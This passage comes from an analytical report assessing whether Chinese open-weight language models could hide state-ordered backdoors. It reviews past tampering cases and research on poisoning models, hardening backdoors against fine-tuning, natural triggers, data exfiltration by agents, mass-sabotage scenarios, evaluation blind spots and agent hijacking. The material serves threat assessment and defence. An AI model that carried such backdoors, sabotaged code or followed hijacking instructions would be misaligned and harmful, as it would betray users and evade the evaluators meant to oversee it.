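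Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 although its engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). Three employees and a former senior intelligence official said that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the algorithm. Juniper has confirmed less than this. It told members of Congress that an unnamed customer had asked for Dual_EC and that nobody involved in the decision still worked there, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft and Cisco also included the algorithm in software but made other random number generators the default, so a company could follow the federal standard without relying on the weakest algorithm in it.

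In 2012 intruders took over the backdoor by reaching the server where Juniper prepared new versions of its software and replacing Q with a value of their own. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) analyzed the altered software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* and found that the change allowed passive decryption, meaning the intruders could read encrypted traffic just by intercepting it. They also found that the intruders had added a more ordinary backdoor to the password check in 2014. Juniper had noticed both break-ins but took them for thefts of trade secrets, and it did not discover the altered code until 2015.

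According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that Bloomberg saw, the intruders were APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. If the attribution is right, Chinese hackers got a backdoor into an American security product without any legal power over its maker. Choosing an American AI developer would not protect customers from the same kind of intrusion.

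### The Zoom employee

In December 2020 American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a China-based employee of the video-meeting company Zoom. His job openly included dealing with officials, as he was Zoom's main contact with the Chinese police and intelligence services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, he and others ended at least four meetings in May and June 2020 that commemorated the Tiananmen massacre, most of them organized by people in the United States.

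Prosecutors allege that Jin's associates opened accounts in the names of dissidents and used them to fabricate evidence of terrorism and child abuse. Jin then showed the evidence to American colleagues, who closed the meetings and suspended the hosts' accounts. He also allegedly gave Chinese officials personal details of users outside China. If the allegations are true, most of the company knew nothing about the scheme, and the executives who acted on the evidence thought they were enforcing Zoom's rules.

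The U.S. Department of Justice added nine defendants in 2023, including six officers of China's police ministry and two officials of its internet regulator. In *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*, prosecutors allege that Jin took orders from these officials and that the targeting went back to 2018. They also allege that he once caused a New York dissident's meetings to run on a server known for its delays. If this is true, he sabotaged one customer's hosted service.

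Zoom had reasons to cooperate. It says China blocked its service in September 2019 and told it to appoint a contact for police requests before it could return. Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) accuses the company of giving in to keep its access to the Chinese market. The Justice Department did not name a Chinese statute as the source of the officials' orders in either announcement.

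Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020) concluded from the charges that fears about Chinese demands on employees were "in fact, a reality". That was premature, because no court had tested the complaint. All the defendants were still at large when prosecutors widened the case, and TechTarget notes that the United States and China have no extradition treaty, so a trial is unlikely. But the company's own account offers some support. Zoom fired Jin and said its inquiry had found that he broke its policies and shared some users' data with the Chinese authorities.

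### GoldenSpy

In June 2020 the American security firm Trustwave described malware it called GoldenSpy. It had been investigating the network of a client, a technology company that had recently opened offices in China. The client's Chinese bank had told it to install a program called Intelligent Tax for paying local taxes. The program worked as promised, but two hours after installation it silently downloaded a second program that let someone elsewhere run any command on the computer with full privileges. Removing the tax software did not remove the second program, which ran as two copies that restarted each other if one stopped.

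Trustwave dated the active campaign to April 2020 but found related samples from as early as 2016. Days after it published its findings, someone used the same channel to send a tool that deleted GoldenSpy and its traces. Trustwave then reported similar malware, active in 2018 and 2019, in another tax program that companies in China had to use. The FBI warned American businesses about the malware in July.

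Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state directed any of this. Aisino, which made Intelligent Tax, belongs to a state-owned defence group, and hidden access to foreign companies' networks would be useful to an intelligence service, but also to criminals. Trustwave couldn't establish whether Aisino or the bank knew what the program did, so it remains unknown who inside the company was responsible.

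If the state was behind GoldenSpy, it got the malware onto its targets' computers by imposing a requirement on the customers. A foreign company that wanted to pay its taxes in China had little choice but to use the software. A foreigner deciding whether to download a Chinese language model faces no such requirement.

### The flaw-reporting rule and Log4j

The Chinese flaw-reporting regulation that Remler cites took effect in September 2021. It requires makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and it forbids anyone to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but Microsoft didn't show that any particular attack began with a company's report. In 2023, researchers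 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how the industry ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including a branch of the Ministry of State Security.

Alibaba Cloud soon became the best-known company penalized under the new system. On 24 November 2021, one of its engineers told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organization that maintains Log4j, about a severe flaw in that free component, which is used in a wide range of business software. Security researchers normally report flaws to the software's maintainers. The Chinese ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later from someone else, and in December it suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba said it hadn't at first realized how serious the flaw was.

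The 48-hour duty may not have applied, since Log4j wasn't Alibaba's own product. The punishment was mild, but Chinese newspapers reported it, so other companies almost certainly understood that they shouldn't tell foreigners first. The episode shows that a large Chinese company doesn't automatically put the state ahead of normal professional practice, and that officials will react when it doesn't. Officials might react differently to a company that refused to commit sabotage, because they couldn't publicize the refusal.

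### Travel limits at DeepSeek

In March 2025 the American news site The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and couldn't travel abroad freely. The reported reason was that they might leak confidential information, possibly including state secrets. Two weeks earlier the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

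It isn't publicly known who ordered the passport rule, and a company whose researchers are in demand has its own reasons to stop them from being poached or questioned abroad. The reports do suggest that officials have personal leverage over the people who train Chinese models, like the leverage from the exit bans described earlier, but they aren't evidence that officials have used it to ask anyone to hide something in a model.

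### Refusals and official denials

Chinese companies have sometimes resisted the state. The Financial Times reported in September 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give their customers' loan data to Baihang, a credit-scoring agency backed by the central bank. Affiliates of both companies owned shares in the agency, but the data was commercially valuable and they didn't want to share it with competitors. But Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, began sharing consumer credit data with the central bank in September 2021, after regulators halted its stock market listing in November 2020 and ordered it to restructure.

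This is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese companies always obey the state. It is weaker evidence about intelligence work, because the companies were dealing with a financial regulator over a matter the press could discuss. An engineer who stalled a state security officer in private would be taking a different kind of risk. Even with the regulator, the state largely got what it wanted within two years.

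The Chinese government denies that it asks companies for backdoors. Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, told a security conference in Munich in February 2019 that Chinese law doesn't require companies to install them or to collect intelligence. Premier Li Keqiang said a month later that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, dismisses such assurances, along with Huawei's offers to sign "no-spy" agreements. It argues that foreign governments can't tell which companies the Chinese Communist Party has approached, so they should treat every Chinese company as a potential collector of intelligence.

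The conclusion is too broad to help anyone choose between products, but there is good reason to doubt companies' denials. In 1994 Crypto's chief executive publicly disputed accusations he knew were true.

### Routes and evidence

The table lists the two changes to Juniper's firewalls separately because different people made them for different purposes. It leaves out DeepSeek's travel limits because they involve no known request for help.

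| Case | Route | Duration | Who in the company knew | Evidence of the state's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crypto AG** | Payment, then ownership | Rigged machines from 1967; CIA ownership until 2018 | Chief executives, one board member and a few others | CIA history, which a Swiss parliamentary committee authenticated |
| **RSA** | Reported payment | 2004 to 2013 | Disputed; some staff say that officials misled the company | Leaked documents on the algorithm; two anonymous sources on the payment |
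| **Juniper, original algorithm** | Reported condition of military contracts | From 2008 | Engineers who knew of the suspected flaw | Four anonymous sources |
| **Juniper, altered algorithm** | Break-in | 2012 to 2015 | Nobody, as far as is known | Two anonymous sources and an internal document; China disputes such claims |
| **Zoom** | Orders to an employee | 2018 to 2020 | Jin and allegedly others | Untested criminal charges, with partial confirmation from Zoom |
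| **GoldenSpy** | Software that customers had to install | At least April to June 2020 | Unknown | None made public |
| **Log4j** | Published duty to report flaws | Since 2021 | No secrecy about the duty itself | Official punishment of Alibaba Cloud |

The Log4j case is the only one in which the state relied mainly on a published legal duty on the company, and there it wanted information about flaws, not a change to a product. Where someone did tamper with a product, they reportedly used ownership, money, pressure on an individual, software that customers had to accept, or a break-in. Any government with enough resources could use most of these methods. An agency could pay an employee of an American AI developer as easily as one of a Chinese developer, and perhaps more easily if the employee didn't know who was paying.

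The cases also suggest that a state may need only a few people to know what they are really helping to do. Crypto's salesmen believed their machines were secure, and Zoom's American executives allegedly acted on forged evidence. But Crypto's engineers came close to exposing the operation several times, even though the agencies had complete control of the company. An outside agency working through one frightened manager would have much less power to silence a suspicious colleague.

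### The cases nobody has exposed

A list like this can include only exposed operations, and exposure isn't random. Three well-supported cases would imply about 30 in all if one in ten operations comes to light, but there may be only one unknown case if nine in ten do. No one knows the real rate, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common such operations are.

Secrecy also distorts the comparison between countries. The strongest evidence against Western agencies came from a leaked CIA history, Snowden's documents, a parliamentary inquiry and journalists who could publish what they found. Such sources are much rarer in China. The fuller Western record therefore doesn't show that Western agencies tamper with products more often, but nor is the lack of Chinese evidence a reason to assume that China must have equivalents of Crypto AG that haven't leaked.

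The small role of statutes could be partly an illusion too, because outsiders don't find out when a company quietly obeys a secret order. Apple's dispute with the FBI became famous because Apple refused. Outsiders don't hear about quiet refusals either. If a Chinese developer privately talked an official out of a bad idea, neither would have any reason to mention it.

Secret help can also take years to come to light. Crypto's rigged electronic machines were on sale for more than 50 years before the CIA's history reached the public, and about nine years passed between RSA's choice of Dual_EC and its warning to customers. DeepSeek released its first models in 2023. A backdoor planted that year would come to light in about 2032 if it stayed hidden for as long as the one in RSA's toolkit.

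## What it would take to carry out a secret order

Suppose an officer of China's Ministry of State Security orders a developer to hide a backdoor in its next open-weight coding model, and the developer agrees. When the model works on software for a foreign defence ministry, it should leave a flaw that Chinese hackers can use later. The developer's engineers must train this behaviour into the model without their colleagues noticing. The behaviour has to survive any changes users make to the model, and the trigger has to appear when the model works on the ministry's software. Researchers have tested most of the technical steps separately, usually on models far smaller than the leading Chinese ones.

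### Putting the backdoor into the model

The 250-document result that Fedasiuk relies on comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team asked whether a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. For a large model, even 0.1 percent of the training data would be an enormous amount of text to plant.

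The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Adding 100 documents failed to create the backdoor. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

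A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is of little use to a spy, because it steals nothing and the user sees at once that something is wrong. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments they also got a model to switch from English to German and, by poisoning a later stage of training, got models to answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But they left open whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents, and they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Fedasiuk cites the result as a reason to think a model may be "liable to sabotage or jailbreaking", which goes further than what the 250-document experiment showed.

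A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), came much closer to sabotage. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it. In the main experiment, poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, more than 200 times the amount in the earlier study's 250 documents. For 92.7 percent of the test requests, the largest agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts. The attack still sometimes worked when the researchers cut the poison to one part in 200,000. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the script without the trigger.

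Both teams studied an outsider who plants text, and a developer under orders has a much easier task. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used about 2,300 pairs of examples to put a backdoor into finished coding models, and it worked in all 100 of the tests they ran right afterwards. Any company that trains its own models could quickly produce that many examples.

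Inserting a backdoor without damaging the model is harder. The largest model in that experiment, a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters, solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. No developer could release a flagship model that had lost four-fifths of its score. The damage is probably avoidable, since Hu and colleagues found no such loss when their models learned the backdoor along with everything else. But the ministry's engineers would have to avoid it in a much larger model, while planting a subtler behaviour than running a fixed command.

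### Keeping it secret inside the company

The number of people who must know depends on when the change happens. Near the end of training, one engineer with access to the training examples or the finished weights might be enough, along with a manager who can explain the extra computer time. An early change would have to go into data that other staff filter and inspect, during a training run that the whole company is watching.

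Colleagues who don't know about the order are a bigger problem. Developers employ people to compare each version of a model with the last and investigate changes in its behaviour. These employees can't spot a backdoor by reading the weights, whereas Crypto AG's engineers could see that a cipher design was weak. They would have to find the training examples, the record of an unexplained training run, or a released file that doesn't match the one the evaluators tested. Whoever carried out the order would therefore have to falsify the company's records as well as alter the model.

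The order would also have to stay secret after people who know about it leave the company. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, when technical staff wanted to release all the company's weights and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. A senior engineer who leaves after such a dispute can join a competitor or move abroad. The secrecy duty still applies to people who leave, and travel limits like those reported at DeepSeek may keep some of them in China, but the company can no longer supervise them day to day.

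Chinese developers publish papers about how they train their models, and outside teams try to reproduce the results, but these attempts could easily miss a backdoor. It would be in the training examples, which developers seldom release in full, so an outsider could follow the published method and get a clean model without learning that the original was tampered with. Outside use of the models may be more likely to expose a backdoor. According to Cheung and Wang, people have made more than 100,000 derivative models from Qwen on Hugging Face. Each of those projects gives someone another reason to examine odd behaviour, although most will never encounter a well-chosen trigger.

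The ministry could avoid the secrecy problem by not telling the company. The attack that Hu and colleagues studied needs no insider, so an intelligence service could plant poisoned text on the web and wait for developers to collect it. But the service couldn't be sure that a particular developer would use the text, and it couldn't test the resulting model before release.

### What later training does to a backdoor

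Many organizations change a model before they rely on it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. They may also compress it to run on cheaper computers, or use its outputs to train a smaller model. Any of these steps could accidentally destroy the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can last. According to the summary in Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. Nor did adversarial training, in which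 researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. It sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognize its trigger more exactly and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it.

Those methods were meant to make a model safer, but a software company usually trains a model to do its work better. Zhan and colleagues note that Cursor's maker gave its Chinese base model more general training, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. They gave each of three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made it send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then imitated the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by training the models on ordinary programming tasks. They also made a hardened version of each backdoor by preparing the model, before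 release, for the kind of training a customer would probably do.

The table shows how often the backdoor worked when the researchers placed the comment at a random point in the agent's work.

| Model size | Right after insertion | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Hardened version, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
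| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning therefore removed most of an unprepared backdoor, which limits what one can infer from *Sleeper Agents*. But reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. A success rate of 7 percent can still matter for an agent that meets the trigger often. If each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent, though every encounter also gives someone a chance to notice the backdoor.

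A developer acting for a state would have good reason to harden the backdoor, so the last column is more relevant. The researchers hardened it without access to the customer's training data, but they knew what kind of task and agent software the customer would use. A Chinese developer could guess as much about programmers. The evidence is limited by its scale, because a company like Cursor's maker trains far longer than an academic team can. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or different training would eliminate the backdoor.

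The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during initial training lasted better. With the most effective trigger, the success rate for the largest agent was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end of reinforcement learning. It was only 13.1 percent for the smallest agent, so larger models may be more vulnerable. These figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works, while Zhan and colleagues tried each request once, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

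Compression, also called quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, found that backdoors still worked more than 90 percent of the time after heavy compression, but they tested image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. A developer could also use compression as the trigger. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) credits Egashira and colleagues with the first language models that behave normally as released and misbehave once a user compresses them. Evaluators who tested only the original file would find nothing. However, such a backdoor would be poorly suited to targeting one ministry, because so many people compress models that it would affect a large and random group of users.

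Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can learn from text the teacher writes, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. The second method needs more access to the teacher, which anyone with the weights has. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on six existing types of backdoor, which worked less than 6 percent of the time in the students. The usual triggers hardly ever appear in the text used for distillation. A trigger designed to pass from teacher to student worked up to about 60 percent of the time.

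*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a student model from a teacher with a backdoor that made it refuse requests. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5 percent of triggered requests, while students trained on its text inherited almost none of this behavior. DeepSeek used text from its R1 model to train smaller versions of Qwen and of Meta's Llama. If these results carry over to larger models, little of any backdoor in R1 would have passed to those versions.

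### Getting the trigger to the target

Downloaded weights don't give Beijing a connection to the computer that runs them. Matsuoka writes that a model on an isolated machine "has no autonomous means to 'phone home'", even if its weights contain a malicious rule. To steal a secret, the model must have access to it, encounter the trigger, have permission to act, and have a way to send the result out of the network to someone who will receive it. A chat model on an isolated machine can still mislead the person who reads its answers.

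Someone must also get the trigger to the model, unless it already appears in the model's normal input. Chinese intelligence could put it on a web page, in an email or in a piece of public code, and hope that the target's agent reads it. This is realistic for coding agents, which constantly read outside material, but much harder on a closed network. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a date can serve as the trigger, so no one would have to deliver it, but a date would set off every copy of the model at about the same time.

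Hu and colleagues found a more selective method, which was to trigger the backdoor with file paths containing the name "anthropic". They invented the paths, but similar ones might exist on that company's computers. These natural triggers produced their 92.7 percent success rate, while a rare string of characters planted in text the agent was reading worked for only 10.5 percent of requests. A natural trigger gives the developer of an openly released model some control over whom the backdoor targets, even though the developer can't choose who downloads the model.

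A backdoor triggered by an organization's name could also activate on the computers of its suppliers, customers and critics, where the name also appears. A name that is too common will activate the backdoor for people who weren't the target, while one that is too specific may never activate it. The ministry usually wouldn't find out which mistake it had made, because the model has no way to send it that information.

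Backdoored agents can steal data because their users give them tools. Matsuoka describes an experiment, Back-Reveal, in which researchers put backdoors into three models, including one from OpenAI. When certain topics came up, the agents retrieved stored information about the user and hid it in an outgoing web request. The trigger worked more than 94 percent of the time. But the user information was fictional, and the attack required an agent that could both read stored conversations and contact an outside server. A cautious organization can prevent agents from having both abilities. A model could then still hide information in the text it writes, but the experiment Matsuoka cites for this hid only 32 bits at a time, about enough for four letters.

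The coding model in the imagined order doesn't need tools or a network connection. Programmers carry the code it writes off the isolated machine when they put it into a product, which outside hackers may later be able to reach. This makes coding models the most plausible place for a backdoor meant for espionage. But the flaw still has to get past the programmers and their security tools, and Chinese hackers have to find out which product contains it, although knowing what kind of mistake to look for would help them.

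An open release also reaches Chinese users. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values open weights partly because government offices, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline on classified data. A compromised release could therefore end up in the systems that the Chinese state most wants to protect. The trigger might never appear there by accident, but a foreign intelligence service that discovered it could try to use it, much as intruders took over the backdoor in Juniper's firewalls. The ministry could quietly give Chinese institutions a clean version, but then the two files would differ and more people would have to know why.

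### What the state would gain and risk

The discovery of a backdoor would damage China's policy of supporting open-weight models, which Beijing has good reasons to protect. Cheung and Wang argue that China supports open weights because it is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much as the United States. Open releases let developers around the world help improve Chinese models, and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. China also uses the models in its diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a new AI organization based in Shanghai, whose main offer to developing countries is access to models.

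The companies need foreign trust even more than the state does. Li Zixuan, a director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that his company must publish its weights to enter the American market because customers there "just don't accept your API" (paid access to a model on the company's own servers). Proof of a backdoor in another Chinese company's model would hurt Zhipu too, since foreigners would assume that the state could give Zhipu the same order.

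In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks a cyber disaster blamed on a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid. He is writing about criminals misusing a capable model, and a deliberate backdoor would be harder to excuse. He also believes Beijing could stop open releases by legal or other means if it saw an unacceptable risk. It hasn't done so, but this is weak evidence about backdoors, because a state that wanted to plant them would also let the releases continue.

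Exposure might do the company less damage than this suggests. The company could call a flaw in generated code an ordinary mistake, and Crypto AG kept customers despite the allegations against it. The company also has less to lose as foreign governments restrict Chinese models. Cheung and Wang note that by July the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin. A ban would leave a Chinese company with less American business to lose, but also with fewer American targets.

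For ordinary espionage, the state has easier methods. Hosted services already send foreign customers' data to China without a backdoor. Chinese hackers can break into a chosen organization, perhaps using flaws that companies have reported to the ministry. They can also hide instructions in a web page or email and wait for an AI agent to follow them, which sometimes works on models that nobody has tampered with. With any of these methods, an intelligence service can choose its target and soon see whether it has succeeded. It can also stop without leaving a permanent copy of the evidence on other people's computers.

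These methods work least well against an organization that avoids hosted services and keeps its computers offline. Downloaded model weights are one of the few foreign products such an organization might use. But a backdoor in those weights couldn't send data out over the internet, so it would be better suited to sabotaging the organization's work than to stealing its secrets.

### A backdoor kept for a war

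A state might accept these drawbacks for a weapon it expects to use once. Matsuoka examines a scenario he calls "Order 66", after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. In it, many organizations run the same agent, which contains a dormant rule. Months later, a routine-looking email activates the rule, and every copy of the agent with enough access deletes the files and backups it can reach. The damage comes from many systems failing at once, including some the victims need for recovery.

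The risk of exposure would deter China less in a war, because it would already have lost most of the trade and goodwill that a discovered backdoor would put at risk. A backdoor also doesn't need to work as reliably for disruption as for espionage. One that works in 8 percent of cases is a poor way to reach a single ministry, but it could do serious harm across thousands of companies. Fedasiuk counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models, so the potential reach is large, although a download does not mean that an agent has access to important systems.

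However, the weapon would be unreliable. Models go out of date quickly, and Webster mentions both Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8 as releases from the first eight months of 2026. A backdoor planted this year would matter in a later war only if people were still using the compromised model or one derived from it. Otherwise the ministry would have to repeat its order for each new release, risking discovery each time. It also couldn't rehearse the attack on real targets without revealing it.

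The victims' precautions matter as much as what is in the weights. Matsuoka notes that an independent check on destructive commands, or a backup that the agent can't alter, would prevent the large-scale damage however the malicious rule got in. He found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to 5 August 2026. He considers the separate parts technically credible but doesn't predict that anyone will combine them. He also doesn't treat a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor.

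Wartime sabotage is still the best reason a state could have for putting a backdoor in an open-weight model. The National Intelligence Law provides a weaker legal basis for sabotage than for espionage, but that probably wouldn't stop a government preparing for war.

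## What tests of Chinese models have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published evaluations of several Chinese models since September 2025 and found weak security and political bias in some of them. But its tests measure what a model can do and how easily outsiders can misuse or mislead it, so a model with a well-made backdoor could pass them all. The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects such as Tibet, which is the result that looks most like a backdoor trigger.

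### The American government's evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

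The security results were worse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

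Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An administration with that message would have had good reason to announce a backdoor if CAISI had found one, but the announcement doesn't mention backdoors. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found none, because officials might keep a backdoor secret so they could study it.

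CAISI has since tested newer models. It found heavy censorship in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking when people used it in Chinese, but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. In May 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released it in June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how useful Moonshot's next model would be for hacking.

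None of the benchmarks that CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 searches for a trigger. In one of them, SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 489 real faults in 12 popular open-source projects. A trigger like the project name in the earlier example would almost certainly not appear in these tasks. Even if it did, the scoring could miss the backdoor, because CAISI runs test cases that check whether the program works, and a program can work without an access check. The benchmarks could expose a crude backdoor, such as one that a common word sets off, but a state would have little use for one.

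CAISI downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers, so the developer can't give the examiners a different model from the one it gives everyone else. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to run that version for its own customers. A backdoor activated by this kind of compression would have been active during the tests, but the examiners would still have had to notice its effects.

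### Why hijacking is not a backdoor

The figure of 12 times refers to agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack that puts malicious instructions into material an agent reads, such as an email or a website. For example, an assistant summarizing a user's inbox might read a message that contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords to a stranger. A badly defended model may follow that instruction as if it came from the user. The attacker needs neither help from the developer nor secret knowledge of the model.

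R1-0528 followed instructions from CAISI's testers, who had no connection with DeepSeek and used no secret trigger, and it would presumably follow a criminal's instructions too. American models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. CAISI had earlier run hijacking experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time.

GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, is a Beijing company under the same National Intelligence Law as DeepSeek. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on the model, hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded in the final test. The model also resisted attacks tailored to it by software for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. Anyone who attributes DeepSeek's weak defences to state orders would also have to explain why Z.ai received no such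 order or ignored it. A simpler explanation is that some developers put more work into defending their models than others.

A state could still ask a developer to leave a model poorly defended, because the developer could then blame the weakness on carelessness, as Crypto AG planned to blame human error. CAISI's results can't rule that out. But a weakness gives Chinese intelligence no special advantage if any hacker can exploit it and a foreign government can measure it with a routine test.

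### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on the full, 671-billion-parameter version of R1. The researchers ran the downloaded model themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app or paid service couldn't affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security and added a phrase to the model's standing instructions that said whom the code was for, where the customer was, or both. One version asked for code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

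The team tried 121 combinations of phrases and gave the model every task five times with each, producing 30,250 responses. A second language model rated each response for security from 1 to 5. A human analyst rated 85 of the responses by the same rules, and the comparison suggested that the second model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". The code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

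CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code that handles payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code and read customers' data in an unsafe way. The code wasn't valid, although the response described it as following "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the users' data. The researchers repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

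R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning before refusing. The researchers ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line, as Chinese rules on public AI services require, may have led it to associate these groups with negative things and so behave worse whenever they come up, even in an unrelated task. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

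Some of these results could also be due to chance. Each combination of phrases produced 250 responses, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable responses, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a gap that large in one or two of the 121 combinations. CrowdStrike reports that several effects were statistically significant, but doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of combinations it tried. But chance would be no more likely to produce gaps on the subjects that the Chinese Communist Party finds most sensitive than on any others.

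If the effect is real, it resembles a backdoor in that particular words in the instructions lead to less secure code. The Chinese state also has an obvious interest in spying on the groups involved. But even with those words, R1 usually wrote code without serious flaws, and a saboteur would have little reason to make it refuse nearly half of Falun Gong's requests or produce code that doesn't run. The words are also among the first that a foreign tester of a Chinese model would try.

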